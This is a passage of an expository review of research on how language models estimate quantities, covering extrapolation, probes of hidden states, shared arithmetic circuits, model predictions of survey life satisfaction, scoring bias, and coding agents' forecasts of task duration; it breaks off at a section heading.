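Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, asked a model for values that often lay far outside the range of the known ones, so averaging the known values could not produce them. They told the model that a function was either a straight line or a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) and gave it two points with *x* between −5 and 5. They then asked for the function's value at 40 points with *x* between 10 and 10,000, each in a separate prompt and without written reasoning.

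For straight lines, the predictions broadly continued the trend. If the known points are (0, 1) and (2, 2), the line reaches 5,001 at *x* = 10,000, whereas a similarity-weighted average would be between 1 and 2. A model that gave a constant answer for unfamiliar inputs would also be far off. For bell curves, the predictions were correctly close to 0, but a model that always answered 0 for unfamiliar inputs would have done equally well. The lines are therefore better evidence, although Lei and Cooper tested only three and judged the fit from graphs.

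The model was applying a structure that the prompt had named. In the researchers' other experiments, several models predicted less accurately when the prompt named the wrong type of function. A misleading resemblance could also remove a model's advantage. Lei and Cooper had GPT-4o search for the best point of the Branin function, a standard test for optimisation methods, using a few measurements and without being told the function's name. It did better than a conventional statistical method. When they moved the best points but chose starting measurements with values like those of the original function, this advantage disappeared. GPT-4o had apparently relied on the shape of a familiar function that the altered one only resembled.

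Asking a model what pattern it sees doesn't reliably reveal the structure behind its predictions. In some trials, a model's predictions formed a rising line, but it answered "unclear" when the researchers asked it to describe the trend. In another, the trend was rising, but the model called it a decreasing line.

### Probes for the size of a number

Researchers can instead look inside a model. Each layer of the network produces a *hidden state* for every token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B). A *probe*, like the ones that Piskorz and colleagues used on series of numbers, learns to predict something from this list. The simplest kind multiplies each number *h* by a learned weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

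$$\hat y=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_dh_d+b$$

Researchers fit a probe's weights on cases with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. If it does well, the model's hidden state contains information about the answer in an easily extracted form.

The seven open models were right only 50% to 70% of the time when asked to compare numbers in different notations. But when Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on the models' hidden states to tell which number is larger, the probes were right between 93.5% and 98.9% of the time.

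The contrast is starkest for Llama-2-7B, with 98% for the probe and 51% for the model's answers. This was one of the two models that imitated the solved example in the prompt, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example, it switched to the other position. Yet its hidden states contained the sizes. (The researchers read those states from a prompt without the example.)

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 8,000 questions, while the models were given one example. After fine-tuning on the same questions, the models answered correctly 92% of the time on average, compared with 96% for the probes. Much of the original gap therefore arose because only the probes had been trained on these questions. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use information they already had, but it may also have improved that information.

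A probe might also make the comparison itself. If a hidden state contains the sizes of both numbers, a probe can subtract one from the other, even if the model never compares them. Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained other probes to estimate each size separately. These estimates were too imprecise to rank numbers within about 15% of each other. For four of the seven models, the probes that read the comparison directly did much better on close pairs, so these models had presumably compared the numbers internally.

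*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a task where a model had to select the right value from about 50 candidates. In one version, a probe recovered the right value in 74% of the cases the model got wrong. A wrong number is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the right one, as the comparisons of rivers and mountains also suggested.

### Economic statistics from hidden states

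Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, applied this method to estimates that economists might actually want. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They then compared the number it wrote with the estimate from a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token. They tested each probe on counties in states it had not seen in training. For US counties, the rank correlations with the true figures were:

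| Statistic | Written answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Share of mortgages at least 90 days in arrears | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model could recall the exact population of many large counties. For less common statistics, its written answers clustered on a few values, while the probes' estimates did not. With only 25 known values to train on, the probes were more accurate than the written answers for most statistics.

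For US companies, the probes did as well on most statistics when the prompt gave only the company's name and the year as when it also named the statistic. The hidden state probably contains general information about a company, such as its size and industry, from which the probe works out the statistic. It probably does not contain a figure for mortgage arrears that the model does not output. For counties, however, naming the statistic in the prompt did help.

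The researchers also trained a small neural network on all but one of the statistics in each dataset and tested it on the remaining one. It usually did worse than the language model's written answers. The model apparently has no common internal scale from which a probe can read every quantity. In the terms of an exemplar model, the hidden states supply relevant features for comparing places, and the probe learns from the known values which features to weight. This is still evidence against a purely superficial representation, because the hidden states capture economic similarities between places.

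Writing out the reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was built on. It did much better on the three county statistics where that model was worst, but not consistently elsewhere. A probe on the older model beat both models on most statistics.

### Shared circuits for "2 + 5" and "two plus five"

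"2 + 5" and "two plus five" are the same problem but share no characters except spaces. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether 13 open models solve both with the same *circuit*, a set of units inside a model that together produce a particular behaviour. The study used 2,000 additions and subtractions with larger numbers, such as 44 + 22, written in digits and in words. The models' median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% with English words, 18% with Spanish and 7% with Italian.

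To find a circuit, the researchers took a problem and a version with the signs flipped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and recorded the model's answer to each. They then estimated how far each unit would move the model towards its first answer if the unit behaved, during the second problem, as it had during the first:

$$\text{score}_i=(a_i-a_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ′ are the unit's activity on the original and flipped problems. *M* measures the model's preference for its first answer, scaled to 1 on the original problem and 0 on the flipped one. The derivative, calculated on the flipped problem, measures how sensitive this preference is to the unit's activity. The circuit consists of the 1% of units with the highest average scores. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it also works for formats in which most of those answers are wrong.

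Of all the units in either the digit circuit or the English circuit, 14.5% were in both. Because the circuits are the same size, each shared about a quarter of its units with the other, compared with 1% for random sets. The overlap was smaller for Spanish (7.8%) and Italian (6.9%), which matches the order of the accuracies. Models with more overlap between digits and English also did better in English (correlation 0.75).

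The same was true of individual problems. Twelve of the 13 models were more likely to answer an English problem correctly when they relied more on the digit circuit. When they barely used it, their answers were almost always wrong. The researchers also tested the effect directly, instead of estimating it, by replacing the circuit's activity. This changed the model's preference more on the problems it solved, and the pattern was much stronger than with random units.

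De Varda and colleagues found that changing digits to words lowers accuracy from 87% to 36%, a large surface effect given that the quantities are identical. But when models do get the worded problems right, they tend to use the same units as for digits, so the models aren't just matching words to memorised answers. The researchers can't say what computation those units perform, and their models answered immediately, without written reasoning.

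### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

An accurate probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the quantity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even if the hidden state does encode the quantity, later layers may never use it. Researchers test whether they do by changing the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes too.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They broke the model's hidden state down into 16,384 features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing 16 of the features that mattered to both changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and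 removing random ones changed 1%.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing certain parts of the hidden state altered the answer, although probes found little information about the count in those parts. In the final layer, probes could read the count from parts that no longer affected the answer.

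Still, there is evidence that language models use some of the quantities that probes find. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked three models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They found a direction in the hidden states that tracked birth year, then shifted the second person's hidden state along it. This changed the models' answers much more often than a shift in a random direction did. They found the same for year of death in the one model they tested on it. For latitude, the shift changed answers little more often than a random one, perhaps because that model was close to guessing on those questions.

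The researchers counted every changed answer, though, including any that changed in the wrong direction. The evidence would be more convincing if moving one person's birth year later made the model more likely to say that the other person was born first, and moving it earlier made the model less likely to say so.

A strange rating is therefore difficult to interpret without this kind of test. A model might give an employee of a unicorn start-up the rating it would give someone who hears unicorns' voices, yet still represent companies and mythical creatures very differently internally. A probe could detect that difference, but researchers would have to change it to find out whether the rating depends on it.

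## Predicted and reported life satisfaction compared

In the main part of their study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the life satisfaction that people reported in large surveys with predictions from the same four language models they tested on invented traits. The models made consistent errors. Surface similarity may have caused some of them, but other possible causes are a lack of text about poorer countries, a tendency to give certain numbers, and the fact that questionnaires cover only part of what makes a person satisfied.

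### 64,000 people in 64 countries

The researchers randomly chose 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. They gave the models the same kind of profile as in the experiment with invented traits and again asked for a rating from 0 to 10. Each profile had up to 46 items about background, money, health, values, religion and politics. One might describe a Brazilian woman aged 25 to 34 with a full-time job, good health and a score of 7 out of 10 for perceived freedom (how much choice and control she feels she has over her life).

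Predictions from LLaMA 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini differed from people's own ratings by 1.57 points on average, and those from Gemma 3 27B, the least accurate model, differed by 1.80. Two statistical methods, ordinary regression and Lasso, a version that drops unhelpful variables, were off by only 1.37. But the researchers had fitted these methods to the reported life satisfaction of 80% of the respondents before testing every method on the other 20%. The language models had no respondents' answers to learn from. The regressions show how well the profiles predict life satisfaction when other answers from the same survey are available, which is a hard standard for a model working from general knowledge.

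An easier standard is to predict the survey average of 7.0 for everyone. If people's ratings followed a bell curve with their actual standard deviation of 2.28, this would miss by about 1.8 points (0.8 × 2.28), about as much as Gemma did. Gemma's ratings averaged 6.0, which is too low. This may be partly because the survey's scale starts at 1 and the prompt's started at 0. A rating 60% of the way up is 6.0 on the prompt's scale but 6.4 on the survey's. But the same adjustment would put the other three models' averages above people's.

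All the models made their largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, and their smallest for people who rated it between 6 and 8. The regressions showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

### Overrated education and underrated income

The researchers fitted the same regression to people's own ratings and to each model's predictions to find out which characteristics the models weighted incorrectly. The regression estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others, including country, stay the same.

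Education has little effect on people's ratings in this comparison, but the models predicted much higher satisfaction for educated people. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, Pataranutaporn and colleagues note in the preprint. The models also gave too much weight to how important a person considers democracy. They correctly predicted that unemployed people and people in poor health are less satisfied, but exaggerated both differences. They gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom. People's satisfaction rises steeply between the second and tenth steps of the income scale, but the models' predictions rose less.

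The result for perceived freedom may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. The question about freedom comes just before the one about life satisfaction, and both use a scale from 1 to 10. Some people may give similar numbers to neighbouring questions, which would strengthen the link between freedom and life satisfaction in the survey. A model whose predictions lack this pattern would then seem to give freedom too little weight, even if the weight were correct.

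### Flattened differences between countries

The same regressions estimate a country effect, which is how much more or less satisfied people in a country are than Americans with the same personal characteristics. In people's ratings, these effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were among the lowest, and Mexico, Colombia and Peru among the highest. In the models' predictions, the effects were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5, and LLaMA's stayed within 0.2 of zero. The predicted effects for Mexico, Colombia and Peru were near zero or negative, although every profile named the person's country.

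Iraq may be a special case. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee's follow-up study, reports that many Iraqi respondents in the same wave of the survey have almost identical scores for income and life satisfaction. If this close match is a fault in the data, the models' predictions for Iraq may be less wrong than they seem.

### Six newer models

For the follow-up study, Powdthavee collected predictions from six newer models in September 2026. He used profiles of 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 10, as in the survey. Respondents had placed their household on a ten-step scale of incomes in their country. The table shows how much average life satisfaction rises with each step, and how much it varies among people on the same step:

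| Source | Rise per income step | Standard deviation within a step | Shortfall in variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.217 | 2.17 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 | 53% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 | 56% |

All six models predicted a slightly steeper rise in life satisfaction with income than the survey shows, though the margins of error overlap. Their predictions were also compressed, varying much less among people on the same income step than the survey responses did.

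Powdthavee's main question was whether the models get the pattern of variation right even when they underestimate its size. In the survey, poorer people differ more from each other in life satisfaction than richer people do. To compare the patterns, he divided the standard deviation on each income step by the average for the same source:

$$D_j=\frac{SD_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k\,SD_k}$$

Here *SD*ⱼ is the standard deviation on step *j*, and *w*ₖ is the share of people on step *k*. If the standard deviations on two steps are 2.8 and 2.0 for people and 1.4 and 1.0 for a model, the model has half as much variation as people on each step, but its pattern across the steps matches theirs perfectly.

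The models largely reproduced the pattern. On the lowest step, people's variation is about 45% above their average, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 58% above its own. On the seventh step, people's variation is 15% below their average, and Claude's was 17% below its own. No model matched the pattern exactly, and Claude exaggerated the variation on the top step. The models also broadly identified the income groups where very low and very high satisfaction are most common, but they often got the percentages wrong. A government could therefore use the predictions to decide where to look for very dissatisfied people, but not to estimate how many there are.

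### Removing income from the profile

The models may have learned directly that poorer people's satisfaction varies more. To test this, Powdthavee removed household income from the profiles of 2,000 respondents and asked Claude Sonnet 5 again. The relative variation in its predictions fell by 0.054 per income step, compared with 0.055 when the profiles included income. The pattern also remained, though somewhat weaker, in the predictions from Gemini and DeepSeek.

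In Powdthavee's other test, which changed only the stated income, the variation in Claude's predictions was lowest partway up the income scale and about a fifth higher at both ends, so it did not fall steadily as income rose.

Claude's pattern depended mostly on other parts of the profile, such as education, occupation, social class and whether the person had gone without food. These details may differ more among poorer people, in which case a model could reproduce the pattern one person at a time, without having learned anything about variation in groups. Ordinary regression, which has no term for variation, still kept much of the pattern. DeepSeek's pattern was closer to people's than the regression's was, Gemini's and Gemma's were about as close as the regression's, and those of the other three models were further away. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare groups,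 but it isn't strong evidence that the models understand inequality.

### Two different income effects

The models of 2025 underrated the effect of income, while those of 2026 seem to overrate it slightly. The two studies measured different things, so this is not necessarily a reversal. Pataranutaporn and colleagues estimated the effect of income with education, health and other characteristics held constant. Powdthavee held nothing constant, so those figures also include the effects of other things that tend to come with a higher income.

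Suppose that each income step comes with 0.4 of a level more education. In this made-up example, people's satisfaction rises by 0.20 for each income step and by 0.04 for each level of education. A model's predictions rise by 0.12 and 0.32. The total rise per income step is then

$$\text{people: } 0.20+0.4\times0.04\approx0.22,\qquad \text{model: } 0.12+0.4\times0.32\approx0.25$$

The model gives too little weight to income itself, but it predicts a steeper total rise because it gives too much weight to education. Both studies could therefore be right about the same model.

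Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.154 points per income step when only the stated income changed, compared with 0.262 across different people. An experiment that changes only income can't be done with real respondents, and Powdthavee doesn't report their income slope with other characteristics held constant, so it is unknown whether the newer models still underrate income. The newer profiles also leave out self-rated health, so they can't show whether the models still exaggerate the effect of poor health.

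### How much should good predictions vary?

Even the best possible predictions vary less than the ratings they predict, an ordinary effect called shrinkage, so compression is not necessarily a defect. Ten people with identical profiles might give ratings from 4 to 10. If their average is 7, predicting 7 for each of them gives the smallest average squared error, because their profiles contain nothing that distinguishes them.

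The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into the part that the profile explains and the part that it doesn't. The best predictions contain only the explained part. If the profiles explain 30% of the variance, the standard deviation of the best predictions is

$$\sqrt{0.30}\times 2.28\approx 1.25$$

In their preprint, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the models' predictions was 1.07 for LLaMA, 1.19 for Gemma, 1.27 for GPT-4o mini and 1.36 for Claude. These are all close to 1.25 and little more than half the standard deviation of people's own ratings. Ideal predictions would also vary about that much less than the ratings.

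The 30% figure is an assumption, but the regression's average error of 1.37 points gives a rough check on it. If those errors followed a bell curve, the profiles would explain about 44% of the variance, and the best predictions would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The errors probably include some very large ones for very dissatisfied people, which would make the true percentage lower than 44%. So the four models may have narrowed the range of predicted satisfaction more than necessary, but not drastically.

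Shrinkage also accounts for most of the compression in the newer models. If profiles explain 30% of the variance within an income step, ideal predictions vary 45% less than people's ratings. Predictions from five of the six models varied 53% to 60% less. If the profiles explain only 20% of the variance, which is possible because they leave out health, even ideal predictions would vary 55% less.

By this reasoning, Gemini's predictions may vary too much. An ideal predictor would have Gemini's standard deviation of 1.64 only if the profiles explained 57% of the variance. Powdthavee disabled written reasoning for GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen but left Gemini on its default setting. He also collected only one answer per profile and did not fix the temperature, so some of Gemini's variation could be random. Random variation would make its predictions look more human without making them more accurate.

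The wording of the prompt may have added to the compression. Powdthavee asked each model to answer as the person "would most likely answer". The most likely answer can be 8 in two groups even if one has a much lower average because more of its members give very low ratings.

### Errors that shrinkage explains

Shrinkage also predicts the large errors about the least satisfied people. With 30% of the variance explained and a simple linear relationship, the average ideal prediction for people who report a satisfaction of *y* is

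$$7+0.3\,(y-7)$$

The average prediction is 7 for people who report 7, 5.8 for those who report 3 (2.8 points too high), and 7.9 for those who report 10 (2.1 points too low). The errors are largest at the bottom of the scale because the average is closer to the top. Since the regressions show the same pattern, only the language models' additional error needs another explanation.

A fairer test would group people by their predicted satisfaction. Among people for whom a model predicts 5, the average report should also be 5. If it is 4, the model is missing dissatisfied people it could have identified. The researchers' data would allow this test. It would be more useful to a government than the comparison by reported satisfaction, because a government using predictions would not know what people had reported.

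### Errors that shrinkage doesn't explain

Ideal predictions have the same average as people's ratings within each group that the profile identifies. If people with degrees average 7.2 and otherwise similar people without degrees average 7.1, the ideal predictions for the two groups have those averages too. A regression fitted to ideal predictions would therefore show the same effects of education, income, health and freedom as one fitted to people's ratings, so the differences Pataranutaporn and colleagues found show that the models misestimated these effects.

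The flattened country effects are also real errors, because each profile named the country. If Ethiopians are two points less satisfied than similar Americans, good predictions for them should be two points lower. Shrinkage can't explain why Gemma's ratings were a point too low on average, either.

Simulated answers can also overstate the relationship between two variables. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) examined ways to simulate survey answers using a small pilot sample. Fine-tuning a model on the pilot data made the relationships between variables too weak with one method and too strong with another. Language models are therefore unlikely to have one general tendency to understate differences.

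### Numbers that models favour

A model may prefer certain scores whatever it is rating. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this preference in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models for random numbers in the range of a rating scale and recorded the probability of each number. They then corrected the models' ratings by making the favourites less likely:

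$$\tilde p(y)\propto p(y)\left(\frac{U(y)}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives the score *y*, *P*ᵣₐₙ𝒹ₒₘ(*y*) is the probability that it picks *y* as a random number, and *U*(*y*) is the probability of *y* in a fair draw. λ controls the strength of the correction. On a scale from 0 to 10, each number comes up one time in eleven in a fair draw. If a model picks 7 five times that often and λ is 1, the correction divides the weight of 7 by five.

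Favourite numbers differed between models, tasks and score ranges. When the request for a random number included the instructions for rating summaries, the correction reduced the average squared error of those ratings from 2.15 to 1.02, although much of the gain came from a single model. The correction hardly improved ratings of how helpful a text was (1.75 to 1.69). Favourite numbers can therefore distort ratings considerably, but they don't always.

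Nobody has measured these preferences in the models that predicted life satisfaction. A preference for 7 would be hard to notice from the averages, because people's average is also 7. It would pull every prediction towards 7, which would weaken the differences between people and between countries. But a pull strong enough to turn Ethiopia's or Zimbabwe's large negative effect into a modest one would also weaken the effects of unemployment and poor health, and the models exaggerated both. A preference for 7 may well contribute to the flattening, but it can't explain why the models understated some effects and exaggerated others.

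### Too little text about poorer countries

Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame some of the errors on training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. For each country, they calculated the size of the errors to expect from a model, given the characteristics of the people there. The expected errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and a lower score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

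The models' errors would be larger in poorer countries even if they had been trained on as much text about those countries as about richer ones. All methods make their largest errors about dissatisfied people, and poorer countries have more people with low incomes and other characteristics that go with dissatisfaction. Repeating the calculation for the regressions, which were fitted to ratings from about 800 people in each country, would test this explanation. If their errors were also larger in poorer countries, a shortage of training text would not be necessary to explain the pattern.

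A further reason for doubt is that Gemma's errors were smallest in Iraq and largest in Mexico, which is hard to explain by a lack of text about Iraq. But Gemma's predictions were a point too low overall, so they were closer in a country where people report low satisfaction.

The effect of income gives better evidence that the models have learned too little about differences between countries. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in countries in the lower half of the Human Development Index than in those in the upper half. All four models predicted nearly the same rise in both halves, which was too small for the poorer countries and too large for the richer ones. The models seem to have used a general relationship that fits neither group. If they had applied what they learned about rich countries to everyone, their predictions for the rich countries should have been right.

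*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* finds a similar weakness in predictions of economic preferences, such as patience and willingness to take risks. It compares eight models' predictions with the answers of about 70,000 people from 74 countries. Each prompt gave a person's demographic details and location. The predictions agreed modestly with individuals' answers and reproduced many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability. They agreed less well with differences between countries, even though the prompts were in the local language.

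The predictions were more accurate for countries with more developed economies and digital infrastructure, but not for those with larger populations or more internet users. If only the amount of text mattered, predictions should have been better for countries with many internet users. However, the number of users only roughly indicates the amount of text, and people may write little online about what a model would need to know. The explanation remains a plausible reason why the models understated differences between countries, especially since one sentence about low satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa moved Claude's predictions partway towards the survey results. But it doesn't explain why the models gave education too much weight across the whole sample.

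### What remains for surface similarity

The characteristics whose effects the models misjudge are the best evidence in these surveys for the surface-similarity hypothesis. A model that follows associations in language might overestimate the effect of education because it treats an educated person as similar to the successful people described in its training text, even when the rest of the profile describes someone with a low income and little freedom. It might overestimate the effects of unemployment and illness for the same reason, since people write about both as misfortunes.

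This explanation fits almost any result. Whether money buys happiness is a very common topic, so one might have expected the models to overrate income as well. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call income a "subtler" influence, but they didn't measure how strongly text associates each characteristic with life satisfaction. A proper test would first measure those associations, from embeddings or the training text, and then check whether they predict which characteristics the models overrate. The results for the invented traits show that a finding in the prompt can spread to related cases, but they don't show that such spreading caused these errors.

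The models might also have counted the same advantage more than once. People with more education tend to earn more, and some of their satisfaction may come from the money. If a model learns the total difference in satisfaction between educated and uneducated people and also adds something for income, it will overrate education without confusing any two cases. The income results are evidence against this explanation too, because double counting should have made the models overrate income.

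### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. They wrote 28 life stories, each usually three to five paragraphs long, and randomly varied details such as the person's income and age at death. They showed pairs of stories to the model and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, who all had to choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model could not have seen the stories together with people's answers, because the researchers tested it before publishing those answers.

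GPT-5.4's choices had a correlation of 0.33 with a random person's when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The correlation between two people was only 0.22, which means they agreed on 61% of the pairs. The model's correlation was higher because it was more consistent than people and followed the majority's underlying preference in an estimated 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. When the same respondents saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time.

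Abdel Haq and colleagues also calculated how much each life was worth in terms of income. GPT-5.4 mostly placed a high value on the same stories that people did. When the model answered immediately, a story worth 10% more income to people was worth about 10% more to the model. The researchers measured the value of a longer life by dividing the effect of longevity on the choices by the effect of income. Their estimates imply that GPT-5.4 valued longevity 45% more than people did and hardship at work 31% less, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true values could be equal. With reasoning, the model valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did, a difference too large to be chance.

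These results count against a strong version of the surface-similarity hypothesis. Changing the age at death from 62 to 88 barely changes a story's text, yet it affected GPT-5.4's choices substantially, and by roughly the right amount relative to income. However, when the model answered immediately, the order of the stories, which is irrelevant, affected its choices five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

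The study provides less evidence about compression, because a model that must choose one of two lives can't give a cautious answer in the middle. It also covers only Americans, about whom there is plenty of text. Adding each respondent's age, gender, family situation and attitudes to the prompt did not meaningfully improve the model's predictions. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have learned what a typical American wants, but predicting one person's life satisfaction requires more than that.

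Smaller models did worse, including GPT-4o mini, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues used for their predictions. Some of the errors in their study may therefore be specific to weaker models. Fitting their regression, with all its controls, to predictions from a model as strong as GPT-5.4 would test this directly.

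## Estimates in practical tasks

Models also often misjudge how long a job will take, how much work a piece of software needs or whether a patient should see a doctor, and people act on such estimates. Some of the studies below test whether surface similarity contributes to these errors, by varying the wording of a request or choosing cases with misleading appearances. Others only compare estimates with true values, so they can't show why the estimates were wrong.

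### Models' estimates of their own speed

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code, summarising documents and solving puzzles, before starting it. The median ratio of estimated to actual time was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o, and the mean ratios were 7.0 and 4.4. The paper's headline figure, that estimates are four to seven times too long, applies only to these two models. The other two, the small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually guessed too low, and their estimates had little or no relation to the actual times.

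These results show an error but not its cause. Garikaparthi's next experiment is more informative because it separated apparent difficulty from actual duration. The models had to choose which of two tasks would take them longer. They were nearly always right on random pairs, so Garikaparthi selected 26 pairs that were harder to judge, including 11 in which the task that seems harder is quicker. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs (18%). The other models were right in about half of them, as they would be by guessing.

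In one of these pairs, a task about a medical report, which Garikaparthi classed as hard, took 15.1 seconds, while writing a short story, classed as easy, took 22.2. The time a model needs depends mainly on how much it writes:

$$t\approx t_0+\frac{n}{r}$$

Here *t*₀ is the delay before the model starts, *n* is the number of tokens it produces, including any reasoning, and *r* is its speed in tokens per second. If a model started at once and wrote 20 tokens per second, the medical report would correspond to about 300 tokens and the story to about 440. A person might well spend longer on the medical report. For the model, tasks take similar amounts of time when their outputs are similar in length. Difficulty helps predict the time only because harder tasks usually need longer answers.

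The evidence that GPT-5 uses this shortcut is suggestive but not strong. A model that guessed would get two or fewer of the 11 pairs right 3.3% of the time, but if all four models guessed, the chance that at least one would do this badly is about 12%. Some of the time differences are also tiny, such as 8.3 versus 8.4 seconds. And Garikaparthi chose these pairs because they were exceptions, so even a sensible forecaster who could judge only by difficulty would do worse than chance.

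Garikaparthi also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. The median ratio was 7.8 at the lowest setting and 3.8 at the highest, probably because the extra reasoning lengthened the actual times, bringing them closer to the long estimates. Qwen3-8B's estimates seem to have partly accounted for its reasoning. With reasoning switched on, it produced three to five times as many tokens, but the median ratio fell only from 0.78 to 0.59, so its estimates must have become roughly two to four times as long.

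### Coding agents

Coding agents are models that write and run programs on their own, often for hours. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares their forecasts of how long tasks will take with the measured running times. Across 235 tasks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of about 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 7. The overestimates were largest for short tasks, and some forecasts for tasks lasting several hours were about right.

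The post also describes an earlier test in which two older models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Both tended to forecast about an hour and a half, whatever the program. To measure this, the researchers fitted a curve to the forecasts:

$$\hat T=a\,T^{\beta}$$

*T* is the actual time, *T̂* is the forecast and *a* is a constant. If β is 1, forecasts are proportional to actual times, and if β is 0, they are all the same. β was 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. With a β of 0.24, a run that takes 16 times as long gets a forecast only 1.9 times as long (16^0.24). Claude's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to its average time of 85 minutes only because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average but needed only 17.5.

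This is compression, though part of it may be ordinary shrinkage, because nobody could foresee every difference in running time from the task descriptions.

In newer models, the compression has largely disappeared. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, published in October, asked three agents for forecasts on 222 tasks and then timed them in separate runs:

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average overestimate | Typical miss | β |
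|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3× | 2.6× | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4× | 2.9× | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3× | 3.8× | 0.89 |

The typical miss measures the size of an error regardless of its direction, so a forecast of half or twice the actual time is off by a factor of 2. In the average overestimate, errors in opposite directions cancel. Fable's and Astra's errors were therefore mostly scatter, with some forecasts too long and others too short, while Sol's forecasts were consistently too long.

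Sol's overestimate was much larger in August than in October, although the model was the same. The average error depends on which tasks the researchers include, so the change in the mix of tasks may be part of the reason. Quick exam-style questions made up a third of the tasks in August and less than a quarter in October.

### Human durations as a possible source

Most text about how long work takes describes people. A model can learn from it that building a website takes days, but the text contains few records of how long a model takes. The model's speed also depends on hardware and network delays, which the prompt doesn't mention. If a model is asked how long it will need to build a website, the nearest familiar case is a person building one. Giving the human duration as the answer would be a clear case of judging by surface similarity, because the two descriptions are almost identical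 but the workers differ greatly in speed.

The median forecast in *AgentTime* was 15 minutes for all three agents, although Fable typically needed twice as long as Sol. This fits the explanation above, as the forecasts seem to depend more on the task than on the agent.

The August study tested the explanation more directly by changing the question. In 4,100 short conversations, the researchers asked models how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Estimates for the human professional were three to four times as long as the models' estimates for themselves. Replacing "complete" with "finish", which means the same thing, changed the estimates by only about 10%.

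So the models don't simply repeat human durations, or they would have given the same estimates for themselves as for people. They may start from a human duration and not shorten it enough. Neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, whose length the agents overestimated most. On long tasks, they expected to be about ten times as fast. In an extreme case, Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding the program LuaJIT would take it 8 hours and a person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

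The small effect of "finish" counts against the idea that exact wording drives these estimates. The estimates could still come from how long people take on tasks with similar topics, but this is a hypothesis. Nobody has traced the estimates to training text, and the hypothesis doesn't fit well with the small open models' tendency to guess too low.

Lack of information about time is clearly part of the problem. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long they had taken on tasks they had just finished. The answers were nearly exact when the agents could use a tool that showed the elapsed time. Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could consult only the record of its work, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time from that record.

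### One software project, two requests

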